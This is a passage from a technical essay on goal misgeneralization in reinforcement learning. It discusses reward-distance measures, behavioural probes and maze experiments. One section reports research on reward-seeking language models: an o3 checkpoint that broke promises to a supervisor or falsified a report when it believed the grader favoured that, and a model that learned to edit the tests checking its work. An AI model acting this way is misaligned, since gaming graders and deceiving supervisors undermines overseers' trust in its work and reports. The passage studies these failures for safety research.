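The problem is worse if α is 0, because the reference policy never encounters a distinguishing maze. The correlation is 1, but the inequality doesn't apply to situations missing from the policy's data. Liu and colleagues point out that the true reward in those situations could be arbitrarily bad without affecting the correlation. Correlation in training therefore can't detect the case that matters most for goal misgeneralization.

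So a correlation between the two rewards holds only for the situations that produced it, and a high correlation doesn't prevent serious conflict elsewhere. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger version of the second point. Unless two reward functions rank all policies identically, or one of them gives every policy the same value, some change of policy increases reward under one and decreases it under the other.

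The direction of the training pressure doesn't carry over from these experiments to goal misgeneralization. In the experiments the reward is wrong, so training pushes the agent towards the proxy, and each situation where the two rewards conflict is a chance for the agent to do harm. In goal misgeneralization the reward is right but the levels are ambiguous, and each conflict the agent meets in training pushes it away from the proxy. We therefore can't use the rates of hacking in these experiments to forecast goal misgeneralization at the same correlation.

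### Equal correlation, different generalization

A more direct test would keep the correlation fixed, change the training data in some other way and see whether learners generalize differently. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, ran such a test on classifiers, which label examples rather than choose actions. One feature of each example determined the correct label, and a second feature, the distractor, only tended to appear with one of the labels.

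Two of their datasets had the following make-up. In both, the correlation between the distractor and the label has a strength of 0.58.

| | Partial exposure | Comparison dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Class A without the distractor | 25% | 8.75% |
| Class A with the distractor | 25% | 41.25% |
| Class B without the distractor | 50% | 37.5% |
| Class B with the distractor | 0% | 12.5% |

The test consisted of class B examples with the distractor. On celebrity photographs, image classifiers did worse on this test after partial exposure than after training on data in which the distractor never appeared. For example, one network trained to tell men from women was tested on blond men, whom it had never seen. It was right 60% of the time if its training data included blond women, and 75% if the researchers removed them. Networks trained on the comparison dataset showed no such drop, although the correlation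 was the same as under partial exposure.

The comparison dataset had an advantage because it contained some examples of the combination used in the test. The result is therefore limited evidence about how networks generalize to unseen combinations, but it does show a weakness of correlation as a measure, since a single number can't identify which combinations are missing.

The share of distinguishing examples has the same weakness. The shortcut "class A if the distractor is present, class B if it is absent" mislabels 25% of the partial-exposure data and about 21% of the comparison data. By that measure, partial exposure should discourage the shortcut slightly more, yet it led to worse results. Dasgupta and colleagues also found that adding the missing combination improved generalization more than lowering the correlation by changing the balance within class A did. If agents learn in a similar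 way, adding kinds of distinguishing levels that training lacks would help more than adding more of a kind it already has.

### Distances between reward functions

Plain correlation is also flawed because two reward functions can differ greatly at each step and still have the same optimal behaviour. Suppose the mouse gets a small bonus for each step towards the cheese and an equal penalty for each step away. With the right adjustment for discounting, this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. This technique, called potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns a number to every state. It changes the correlation between the cheese reward and the corner reward without changing how ambiguous the goal is.

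The EPIC distance in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* avoids this problem. It converts each reward function into a standard form that shaping doesn't change, calculates the correlation ρ between the standard forms, and converts ρ into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. Applying this formula to the correlation between episode returns in the two-place maze, with the coin-tossing mouse, gives a distance of √α. An α of 1% becomes 0.1 and an α of 0.01% becomes 0.01, so small values are easier to tell apart as distances than as correlations.

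EPIC still needs a distribution of transitions, or moves between states, to compare rewards on. The paper that introduced EPIC tested the effect of this choice with a reward function called Mirage, which matched the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gave more reward than the real goal did. In data from an expert policy, which never went near the spot, the distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005. In data from random actions it was 0.017, smaller than the distance for a learned reward that trained agents well. The distance was large, at 0.397, only in data that mixed expert and random behaviour. Agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

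EPIC's inventors therefore recommend data that covers all plausible transitions, including ones that cannot happen in training but might in deployment. Such data is sensible for checking a reward function but unsuitable for measuring ambiguity, because EPIC then measures how much two goals differ in general, and its value is the same whether training includes many distinguishing levels or none. In one small grid, two reward functions had the same optimal policy as long as the agent always moved where it intended, but their EPIC distance was 0.27 because they called for different routes if the agent might slip. Training in the grid without slipping would leave the goal exactly ambiguous. EPIC also tests rewards on physically impossible moves, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that learned reward functions can give inaccurate values for these moves.

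*STARC: A General Framework For Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes a later family of distances that takes the environment into account. It standardizes the rewards using the environment's actual transitions, rescales them and measures the distance between the results. The distance is 0 exactly when both reward functions rank all policies in the same order. In the version in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a distance near 1 means the rankings are nearly opposite.

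A designer could treat the whole training distribution as one environment that begins by sampling a level. If the mouse makes a single choice in each maze, and each maze is weighted by its probability, the STARC distance between the cheese and corner rewards is again √α, but this time it doesn't depend on a reference policy. The standard form subtracts the average return in each maze, much as within-maze correlations do, and the comparison covers every possible choice, including those that no policy in the data makes. The weighting is essential because if all mazes count equally, making the distinguishing ones ten times as likely doesn't change the distance.

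A small STARC distance on the training levels is a reliable sign of ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues proved that the distance limits how much intended return an agent can lose by choosing one policy over another because it earns more proxy reward. If the distance is small enough, an agent that maximizes the proxy reward loses little intended return in training, so training does little to discourage pursuing the proxy.

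A large distance is less reassuring. It guarantees that the two goals disagree strongly about some pair of policies, but both policies may be bad. Suppose an agent can always reach any of three places, and the intended goal ranks them A, B, C while the proxy ranks them A, C, B. The distance is above 0, but a competent agent goes to A under either goal, so training never distinguishes the two goals. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the geometry behind such cases. As one reward function gradually changes into another, the best policy can stay the same for a while and then switch abruptly. The distance rises smoothly, so it doesn't show where the switch occurs.

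In practice, STARC tracks regret fairly well. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, measuring how much an agent would lose by optimizing one when the other was correct. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.86 for a standard version of STARC and 0.78 for EPIC. Distances estimated from samples were less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, two equivalent reward functions should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was about 0.9, compared with 1.7 for opposite rewards. The researchers attribute this to noise, which always pushes the estimate upwards. The estimates still ranked the reward functions correctly, but a designer who took them literally could conclude that ambiguous levels separated the goals well.

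A distance between rewards would be most informative if the designer calculated it on both the training levels and the levels expected in deployment. The danger arises when two goals are close on the training levels but far apart on the deployment levels. The experiments on EPIC and STARC compare distances with the performance of agents that optimize the wrong reward. They don't test this use, because they don't measure how often agents trained on the right reward pursue a proxy.

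## What do tests on held-out distinguishing levels measure?

A behavioural probe tests the trained agent in new distinguishing levels, so it can show which goal the agent has learned. Correlations and distances between rewards can't show this because they describe the training levels, not the agent.

### Three scores

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their trained agents on 256 levels from the generator that makes mostly distinguishing levels. They scored the agents' behaviour with both the intended reward and a proxy reward that they never used in training. They also measured each agent's return on 256 non-distinguishing levels, to check that it could do the task it had trained on.

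All three scores are necessary because a low intended return can have several causes.

| Intended return, distinguishing levels | Proxy return, same levels | Return, non-distinguishing levels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | The agent pursues the intended goal |
| Low | High | High | Goal misgeneralization |
| Low | Low | High | The agent gets lost in the new levels, or pursues some other goal |
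| Low | Low | Low | The agent never learned the task |

In both cheese mazes, agents from every training method did well in non-distinguishing levels, and proxy return rose where intended return fell. This is the pattern of goal misgeneralization. In the keys and chests maze, agents trained only on levels with plenty of keys failed the competence check, doing badly in levels with few keys.

The third row of the table is the hardest to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns of the same problem in language models, where consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. It addresses this by also decoding the model's plans and its representation of the environment from its activations.

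Both returns can also be high in the corner maze, but not in the dish maze, where the mouse can collect only one of the two objects when they are apart. Some mazes are unsolvable, so even a perfect agent would score below 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore use agents trained only on distinguishing levels to indicate the highest score to expect.

### Where the failures are

An average return over 256 levels can hide a pattern in where the mouse fails. An average of 0.9 might come from a mouse that misses the cheese a tenth of the time wherever the cheese is, or from one that always misses it in a tenth of the places.

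Abdel Sadek and colleagues built 122 versions of one corner maze that differed only in where the cheese was. They ran an agent for 512 steps in each version and coloured each square by the average return when the cheese was there. Agents generally succeeded with the cheese in more positions if they had trained with more distinguishing levels or with more advanced methods of searching for high-regret levels. Some agents had "blind spots", cheese positions where they failed even though they found the cheese elsewhere.

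An agent can therefore appear to pursue the intended goal in one part of a maze and not in another, so a probe that happened to avoid the blind spots would give too favourable a result. The maps cover a single layout and, for each training set-up, only the first of eight training runs, so they don't show whether another run would have the same blind spots.

### Accidental successes

An agent that ignores the coin in CoinRun will sometimes run into it anyway, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would collect a coin that was invisible to it. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than they would have if it were invisible, which suggests that the coin had some influence on them.

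A baseline like this can also correct the raw counts. Suppose an agent that can't see the coin collects it in 30% of levels, while the trained agent collects it in 37%. If the trained agent ignores the coin in a share q of levels and successfully goes for it in the rest, it misses the coin in 0.7q of levels. It misses 63%, so q is 0.9, and the raw miss rate understates how often the agent ignores the coin.

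Visibility caused a different problem in a test of colour against shape. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 82% to 94%.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found a flaw in this test. The software shrinks each image from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent sees it, which makes the line invisible in about half of the levels and the gem in about a fifth. If the two disappear independently, an agent with no preference, which takes whatever it can see, would choose the gem about 65% of the time instead of 50%. The observed 89% is still well above 65%, but it is weaker evidence of a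 preference for colour than it would be against a 50% baseline.

The researchers rebuilt the test in a 5-by-5 maze without dead ends, using objects that stayed visible. An agent heading for a yellow line still stepped on an invisible second object on the way about 20% of the time, so they counted an agent as fully preferring an object if it reached that object first in 80% of tests.

### A goal or a fixed program?

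A probe that records only where an agent ends up can't distinguish pursuit of a goal from a fixed routine that happens to lead to the same place. Langosco and colleagues included a test for this in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization, adapting it from *Agents and Devices* (2018). The test compares two explanations of a path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible goals R

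p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible devices d

Here η is the prior probability of each goal or device. In the experiment, an agent takes the best action for its goal, apart from some random moves. A device is a fixed table that maps the kind of square directly ahead to a move, also with some random moves. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new levels and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first sum than under the second.

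In the small grid world, every accessible square was a possible goal, and when the real goal moved, so was "wherever the goal is now". The path to the wrong square had a log-probability of −14.1 under the agent explanation and −30 under the device explanation, so it was about eight million times as likely under the agent explanation. The path that got stuck had log-probabilities of −72 and −69 respectively, which favours the device explanation.

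Langosco and colleagues generated these paths by rule rather than taking them from trained networks, so the experiment shows only that the test can separate clear cases. The test's result also depends on which devices the second sum includes. A short program that runs right and jumps over obstacles would reproduce much of what the CoinRun agent does, so the test might classify the agent differently with a richer set of devices. The researchers say that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define.

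*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a later measure of how far a system can be seen as optimizing a goal, which may be easier to apply to large neural networks. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no objective measurement is possible. A designer can still use a probe without settling this dispute or deciding whether "goal" is the right word. If an agent reliably reaches the corner and leaves the cheese in new mazes, the designer knows what to expect from it.

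### The same training, different goals

The simplified maze cut training time from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek could train agents in batches of 100 that differed only in random seed. The seed sets the network's starting weights and the particular training levels. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 held-out levels and used average episode length to check competence. A trained agent takes about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent that moves at random.

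In the first batch, the agents learned to reach a yellow line. When they had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, but several equally competent agents had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

The likely reason is that the images represent yellow as a mixture of red and green. An agent that learned to find the yellow line through the red channel can see a yellow gem but not a green line, while one that relies on the green channel can see both. To test this, the researchers trained new agents against a black background and made them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. An agent's choice in this test accounted for 56% of the variation in how it chose between the red line and the yellow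 gem, so the colour channel explains much but not all of the behaviour.

This spread limits what any measure of the training levels can predict. All the agents in a batch trained on the same distribution, so a measure such as α, a correlation or a distance between rewards has the same value for all of them. If half the agents end up with each preference, the best such measure could predict the even split, but a prediction for any one agent would be right only half the time.

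The spread in behaviour between seeds is also a measure of ambiguity. It could be expressed as entropy, which for two goals is 1 bit if the agents split evenly, 0.47 bits if 90% agree and 0 if they all do. But agreement doesn't prove that the training levels separated the goals. Langosco and colleagues saw consistent behaviour across several seeds in CoinRun, even though the coin was always at the end of the level in training. The learner's inductive biases apparently favoured the same goal each time. The spread therefore measures only the ambiguity that those biases leave unresolved.

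*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) had already used variation between seeds as a warning sign in image recognition, medicine and language processing. Models trained with different seeds performed equally well on ordinary test data but differed on stress tests. Harder conditions alone should have made all the models worse in much the same way.

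With language models, repeating only the last stage of training may miss most of the variation. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports on 278 models that differed only in the random seeds of their pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. After the same further training, or fine-tuning, only 15 generalized well. The researchers then fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 different seeds each. Changing the fine-tuning seed generally didn't change whether a model generalized well, and results varied significantly only for borderline models. The experiment measured accuracy, so we don't yet know whether goals behave in the same way.

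### What a clean result rules out

Suppose an agent passes all 256 levels of a probe. If it really fails in a share p of such levels, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)²⁵⁶. The highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the general formula, which they derived for small medical trials:

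upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 256, the limit is about 1.2%. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same kind of bound for reinforcement learning policies. About 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, but the number needed rises quickly if some fail.

Detecting much rarer failures requires much larger tests. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), ruling out a 0.1% rate of harmful answers in a language model at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 prompts without a harmful answer. An agent that failed in 0.1% of levels would pass a 256-level probe 77% of the time.

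These limits apply only to levels like the ones in the test. They also describe a single agent, and testing it on more levels doesn't show what another training run would produce. Suppose eight agents trained with different seeds each pass 256 levels. The 2,048 successes come from only eight training runs, so by the same formula, up to 31% of runs could still produce an agent that misgeneralizes. If 100 runs all produced agents that passed, the limit would fall to about 3%.

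A batch of training runs can miss a rare outcome. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and exactly one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, a batch of 100 runs would contain none 82% of the time.

### Changing what a language model believes

In a maze, researchers can separate the intended goal from the proxy by moving the cheese. Varying the training tasks doesn't separate them if the proxy is "do whatever the grader rewards", where the grader is the automated process that scores a language model's outputs in training. A model that successfully pursues this proxy earns full reward on every training task, so the distinguishing share is zero.

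In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research instead changed what the model believes about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of Python code and users who preferred another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. If each copy tends to write in the style it thinks the grader prefers, the researchers call the model "reward-seeking".

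The documents described the grader's and users' preferences as conflicting because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. The researchers instilled the beliefs by fine-tuning because a model might treat a strange claim in its prompt as false or as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 identified such a test and wrote the code in the style that users wanted.

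They also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, against fictional EU laws. The score for each pair is a difference in log-odds:

gap = logit(rate of a style when the grader prefers it) − logit(rate when the grader prefers the alternative)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Log-odds make it easier to compare styles that the model already uses very often or very rarely.

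To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. Training moved the version's scores towards users, so the method seems more reliable for comparing models than for judging one model alone.

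They then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training, while the gaps between the other authorities changed little. The growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

The most striking result came from a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete the work. In the documents, the leadership always preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

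| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

So the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report.

The method also picked out models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to edit the tests that checked its work. In one comparison of coding styles, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the shift from 2 points to 15.

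Højmark and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. They had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times to get reliable results, so finding no gap in a new model might only mean that the set-up was poor. Models did not always recall the planted facts during complex tasks. Fine-tuning may also have changed the models in other ways, and the researchers did not check broadly for this. If the documents made one authority more believable than another, the gap could be misleading for a single model, though this would not easily explain a change between checkpoints. The evidence for an upward trend comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. More capable models might also notice that their beliefs had been altered.

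### The proxy still needs a name

A probe measures how one training run resolved the ambiguity between the goals that the researchers thought to compare. Højmark and colleagues note that an authority they left out of their comparison, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence behaviour more than the grader does.

It is easy to misidentify the proxy an agent has learned. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest near the end wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was present. This would suggest that the proxy was "go to the wall", but the test with the permeable wall ruled that out.

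Researchers can also miss a proxy because they expect no ambiguity. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. They expected no misgeneralization because the line was visible in only one colour channel. But the agents split roughly evenly when they had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why. Brown and Young tested agents' preferences more widely, in more than 250 new environments, but they too had to choose the colours and shapes in advance.

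## Does the share of distinguishing levels predict how often agents misgeneralize?

To test whether α predicts how often agents misgeneralize, researchers can train agents at several values of α and run the same behavioural probe on all of them. If misgeneralization becomes rarer as α rises, a designer could use the resulting curve to estimate the rate expected at a given α. A harder test is whether a curve from one environment also holds in another.

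### Random coins in CoinRun

In an early experiment of this kind, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the fraction of training levels in which the coin was in a random place instead of at the end. They counted two kinds of failure. An agent failed in capability if, on training levels, it died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level. It misgeneralized if it missed the coin and went on to the end, which they measured on levels with randomly placed coins.

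Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved goal generalization, and larger fractions improved it further. The paper reports the rates only in a graph. Agents in this study normally trained on 100,000 levels, so 2% would be about 2,000 levels, and an agent could encounter each one many times.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues later wrote that placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels prevents goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. This slightly overstates the result, because higher shares helped more. They also point out that the earlier study tested no share between zero and 2%, so it can't show where the improvement begins.

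*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) followed Langosco and colleagues' recipe to train an agent with the coin always at the end of the level. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a scripted agent that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Dividing the trained agent's failure rate by the scripted agent's corrects for accidental successes, and implies that the trained agent ignored the coin in about 92% of levels (0.4087 ÷ 0.4450). A curve of raw success would therefore start at 59% when α is 0, and readers could mistake almost complete misgeneralization for partial success.

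### How far the goal moves

α measures how often the goals come apart, but two other experiments also changed how far apart they were. In the first, Langosco and colleagues put the cheese at a random spot within a region in the upper right corner of the maze. They increased the size of the region from 1 to 16 and tested the agents with cheese anywhere. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents went on using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

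This is surprising if we look only at α. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any of the nine squares in a 3-by-3 region, α is 89% for the proxy "go to the corner", because eight of the squares are away from the corner. But a mouse could also learn to go to the corner and then look for cheese nearby. That policy does well in nearly all of these levels, so training hardly discourages it, and it fails when the cheese is on the other side of the maze.

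Shah and colleagues ran the second experiment in CoinRun, with a different learning algorithm and ten training runs per setting. They drew the coin's position at random from a stretch at the end of the level, in steps of 10% of the level's length. Agents that trained with coins in the last 20% collected coins anywhere in the level. The researchers call this "mild diversity". The coin did stay close to the end, but its possible positions were 80%, 90% and 100% of the way along, so it was short of the end in about two-thirds of training levels. The experiment therefore shows that a small range of positions can be enough in CoinRun when α is high, but it doesn't show that a small α is enough.

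When Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the cheese near the corner in distinguishing levels, agents trained on randomly drawn levels did badly in the full maze however large the allowed region was. We therefore can't learn from this experiment how much range matters once distinguishing levels are common enough.

### The sweep in three mazes

The most systematic evidence comes from the main experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who trained agents in each of three mazes at values of α from 0.00001 to 0.1, plus 0 and 1 for comparison. In each round of ordinary training, the program drew a fresh batch of levels from the chosen distribution, and the agent learned from all of them. Training lasted 200 million steps in the two cheese mazes and 400 million in keys and chests. They then measured each agent's average return on 256 new distinguishing levels.

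In every maze, return on these levels fell once α dropped below some threshold. Agents misgeneralized until α reached about 10% in the corner maze and in keys and chests, but in the dish maze they pursued the cheese reliably once α reached about 1%. The competence and proxy scores confirmed that goal misgeneralization caused the low returns.

These thresholds are approximate because the paper reports the returns as curves and the values of α are widely spaced. The corner maze had eight training runs per setting, but the paper gives the number for the other two only as N. Near a threshold, some runs may succeed while others fail. If four of eight runs earned the full return and the other four earned nothing, the standard error of their average would be about 0.18.

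The curves also show average return, not the misgeneralization rate. An average halfway between success and failure could mean that half of the agents always pursue the proxy, or that every agent pursues it in half of the levels. A designer could deal with the first case, but not the second, by training several agents and discarding the ones that pursue the proxy.

### Within one environment and across several

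Within each maze, increasing the share of distinguishing levels (α) reduces misgeneralization, mostly around a threshold. A designer who had already measured this relationship for a maze could use it to choose α for the next agent trained there in the same way.

But this forecast is limited, because measuring the curve requires training and probing many agents first. The curve also holds only for agents trained in a similar way. In the dish maze, for example, longer training stopped misgeneralization at α = 0.1%, well below the threshold at 200 million steps. Methods that search for high-regret levels also lower the threshold, because they make the agent train on distinguishing levels more often than α implies.

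The same share of distinguishing levels gives different outcomes in different environments. At α = 1%, agents reliably went for the cheese in the dish maze but misgeneralized in the corner maze and in keys and chests. A general rule that 2% is enough, based on the CoinRun result, would have worked in the dish maze but failed in the other two.

Averaging the thresholds from known environments wouldn't help much. If the designer used the geometric mean of two mazes' thresholds to predict the third, the prediction would be 10% for the dish maze, which is ten times too high, and about 3% for either of the others, which is a third of what the agents needed. Underestimating the threshold is worse, because the designer would stop adding distinguishing levels too early.

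Theorem 1 allows for thresholds like these but can't predict where they lie, because the training tolerance ε isn't known beforehand.

### Why the thresholds differ

One possible reason is that a proxy-pursuing agent loses more return on a distinguishing level in some environments than in others. Another is that the runs contained different numbers of distinguishing levels. The table compares both at the share where each environment showed good or greatly improved generalization. The regret figures are rough estimates on a scale where the best return is about 1.

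| Environment | Share | Distinguishing levels in training | Expected regret of pursuing the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese on a dish | 1% | 15,600 | Just under 0.01 |
| CoinRun | 2% | About 2,000, seen repeatedly | 0.008 |
| Keys and chests | 10% | 312,000 | 0.005 to 0.03 |
| Cheese in the corner | 10% | 156,000 | Up to 0.09 |

The CoinRun regret is calculated by assuming that an agent pursuing the proxy misses 41% of randomly placed coins, as the agent trained in 2023 did. The range for keys and chests is based on the invented collection times from earlier.

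On these figures, differences in regret could explain why keys and chests needed a higher share than the dish maze, but not why the corner maze did. Hoarding keys often only delays the reward, so it may take ten times as many distinguishing levels to produce the same pressure against it. But a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there loses nearly the whole reward, much like one that goes to the wrong object in the dish maze. The corner maze still needed about ten times the dish maze's share.

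The number of distinguishing levels doesn't explain the gap between the two cheese mazes either, because their standard runs were equally long. The number may still matter within a single maze. At α = 0.1%, a dish-maze run of 1.5 billion steps contains about 11,700 distinguishing levels, close to the 15,600 in a standard run at 1%, and agents eventually generalized well in both runs. This fits the idea that agents need a certain number of distinguishing levels, though the longer run also contained far more ordinary ones.

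The clearest result is that agents under ordinary training misgeneralize more often when the proxy is more visible. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, called channels, each of which marks where something is. In the main experiment, one channel marked the cheese and six identical channels marked the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the copies to give the agent a slight bias towards the dish. With a single dish channel, agents under ordinary training were somewhat robust, even at small values of α, but they became much more likely to misgeneralize as the researchers added channels.

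Adding channels doesn't change the levels, the rewards or the available routes, so α, expected regret, the correlation between the rewards, and the EPIC and STARC distances all stay the same. No measure that uses only the levels and their rewards could have predicted the difference.

With one channel, though, the cheese and the dish look equally prominent, so an agent with no preference would reach the cheese first about half the time. Some of the apparent robustness at very low α may therefore come from indifference. This doesn't weaken the main finding, since extra channels still changed what agents did at the same α.

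The dish maze had the lowest threshold, more likely because of what the mouse learns from ordinary levels than because of visibility, since the six channels should have made the dish maze harder. In its ordinary levels, the cheese and dish can be anywhere as long as they are together, so the mouse learns to reach every part of the maze. It only has to learn from the distinguishing levels which object to follow. In the corner maze, ordinary levels only reward going to the corner, so the mouse must also learn from the distinguishing levels to find cheese everywhere else.

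The competence checks don't rule this out, because the ordinary levels used to test agents in the corner maze also had cheese in the corner. A mouse could pass without being able to follow cheese to other places. To test the explanation, researchers could first train the mouse to reach some third object all over the maze, then repeat the sweep. If the threshold fell to about 1%, skill rather than goal ambiguity would explain much of the difference between the two mazes.

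The comparison is less exact because training differed in other ways, any of which could move a threshold. The agents in keys and chests trained for twice as long as those in the cheese mazes and had a stronger incentive to keep trying varied actions. The CoinRun agents had a learning rate ten times that of the maze agents and saw a fixed set of levels instead of fresh ones.

### What a proper test would need

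A proper test of whether the share of distinguishing levels predicts misgeneralization in new environments would need many environments, because each one is a single data point. It would also need different kinds of proxies, such as places, objects, colours and useful intermediate steps. Training a thousand more agents in the corner maze would locate its threshold more precisely but would hardly help a designer predict what happens in a different game.

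The researchers would also have to choose the measure, and the formula that turns it into a predicted rate, before seeing the results, because with only four environments it is easy to find a pattern afterwards. Three of the four expected regrets in the table above are fairly close together, which might suggest that agents generalize well once expected regret reaches about 0.01. But one of those three values is partly a guess, and the corner maze doesn't fit the pattern. The pattern is worth testing on new environments but isn't evidence that the rule works.

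The score should be the formula's prediction error on environments not used to choose it. This error should be lower than that of a simple guess, such as the average rate in the environments already studied. Many of the test cases should have intermediate rates, because almost any measure would seem to predict well if half of them had an α of 0 and the other half an α of 1.

Such a test could also compare α with expected regret and the correlation between the rewards as predictors of misgeneralization. Within one maze, raising α from 0.1% to 1% also raises expected regret and lowers the correlation, so varying α alone can't show which measure predicts best. The test would also have to vary something else, such as how much reward an agent loses by pursuing the wrong goal on each distinguishing level. Each setting would need several training runs, because the random seed can change the result.

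No published study seems to have tested α in this way. The closest is by Brown and Young, who predicted the preferences of 298 maze agents from descriptions of their training. They fitted one set of 57 numbers to the behaviour of some agents and used it to predict how others would choose between pairs of objects.

They tested these predictions on training sequences held out of the fitting, a quarter at a time. In two harder tests, they fitted the model to agents trained on one task to predict the choices of agents trained on two, and fitted it to agents trained without distracting objects to predict the choices of agents trained with them. In every test, the model's predictions were closer to the observed choices than a uniform guess or the predictions of four altered versions of the model.

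This shows that researchers can forecast generalization for training they haven't yet tried, at least in a simple setting. But Brown and Young did not use the share of distinguishing levels as a predictor. They used only one kind of maze, one network design and one learning algorithm, with a single training run for each agent. Their held-out cases were new training sequences in a familiar maze, so we don't know how large the forecast errors would be in a different environment.

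## Do facts about the learner improve the prediction?

Suppose every training maze contains a single object, a red cross, and the agent gets a reward for reaching it. Two possible proxies, "go to the red object" and "go to the cross", give the same reward as the intended goal in these mazes, whatever the agent does. For both proxies, α is 0, the correlation with the intended reward is 1, and the distance from it is 0 by any measure.

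A measure that uses only the levels and their rewards therefore has the same inputs for both proxies and must return the same result. It can show that the goal is ambiguous, but not whether the agent will follow colour or shape when it has to choose between a red ring and a blue cross. A designer could rank one proxy above the other by counting how many pixels each feature affects, but that assumes something about which features the network responds to.

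Trained agents do have preferences in such cases, but these vary. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line usually followed colour, while Brown and Young's more often followed shape. Even within Brown and Young's experiment, an agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Any measure that ignores the learner would give these two training distributions the same score.

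The same thing can happen in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a model was trained by reinforcement learning on questions whose correct answer was always option A. The model learned to choose answers by their position, even though every training example was factually correct.

### What the maze agents preferred

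Brown and Young trained their agents in 8-by-8 mazes with one goal object. The object varied in color (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring), giving 12 possible goals. Each agent saw the maze as an image and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and -0.1 on every other step. Each training stage lasted 3 million steps.

They trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black goals. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. Another 190 agents trained, in at least some stages, with a distractor, a second object that earned no reward when reached.

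They then tested all 298 agents on every pair of 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never been a goal. Each agent played 100 episodes for each of the 276 pairs, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

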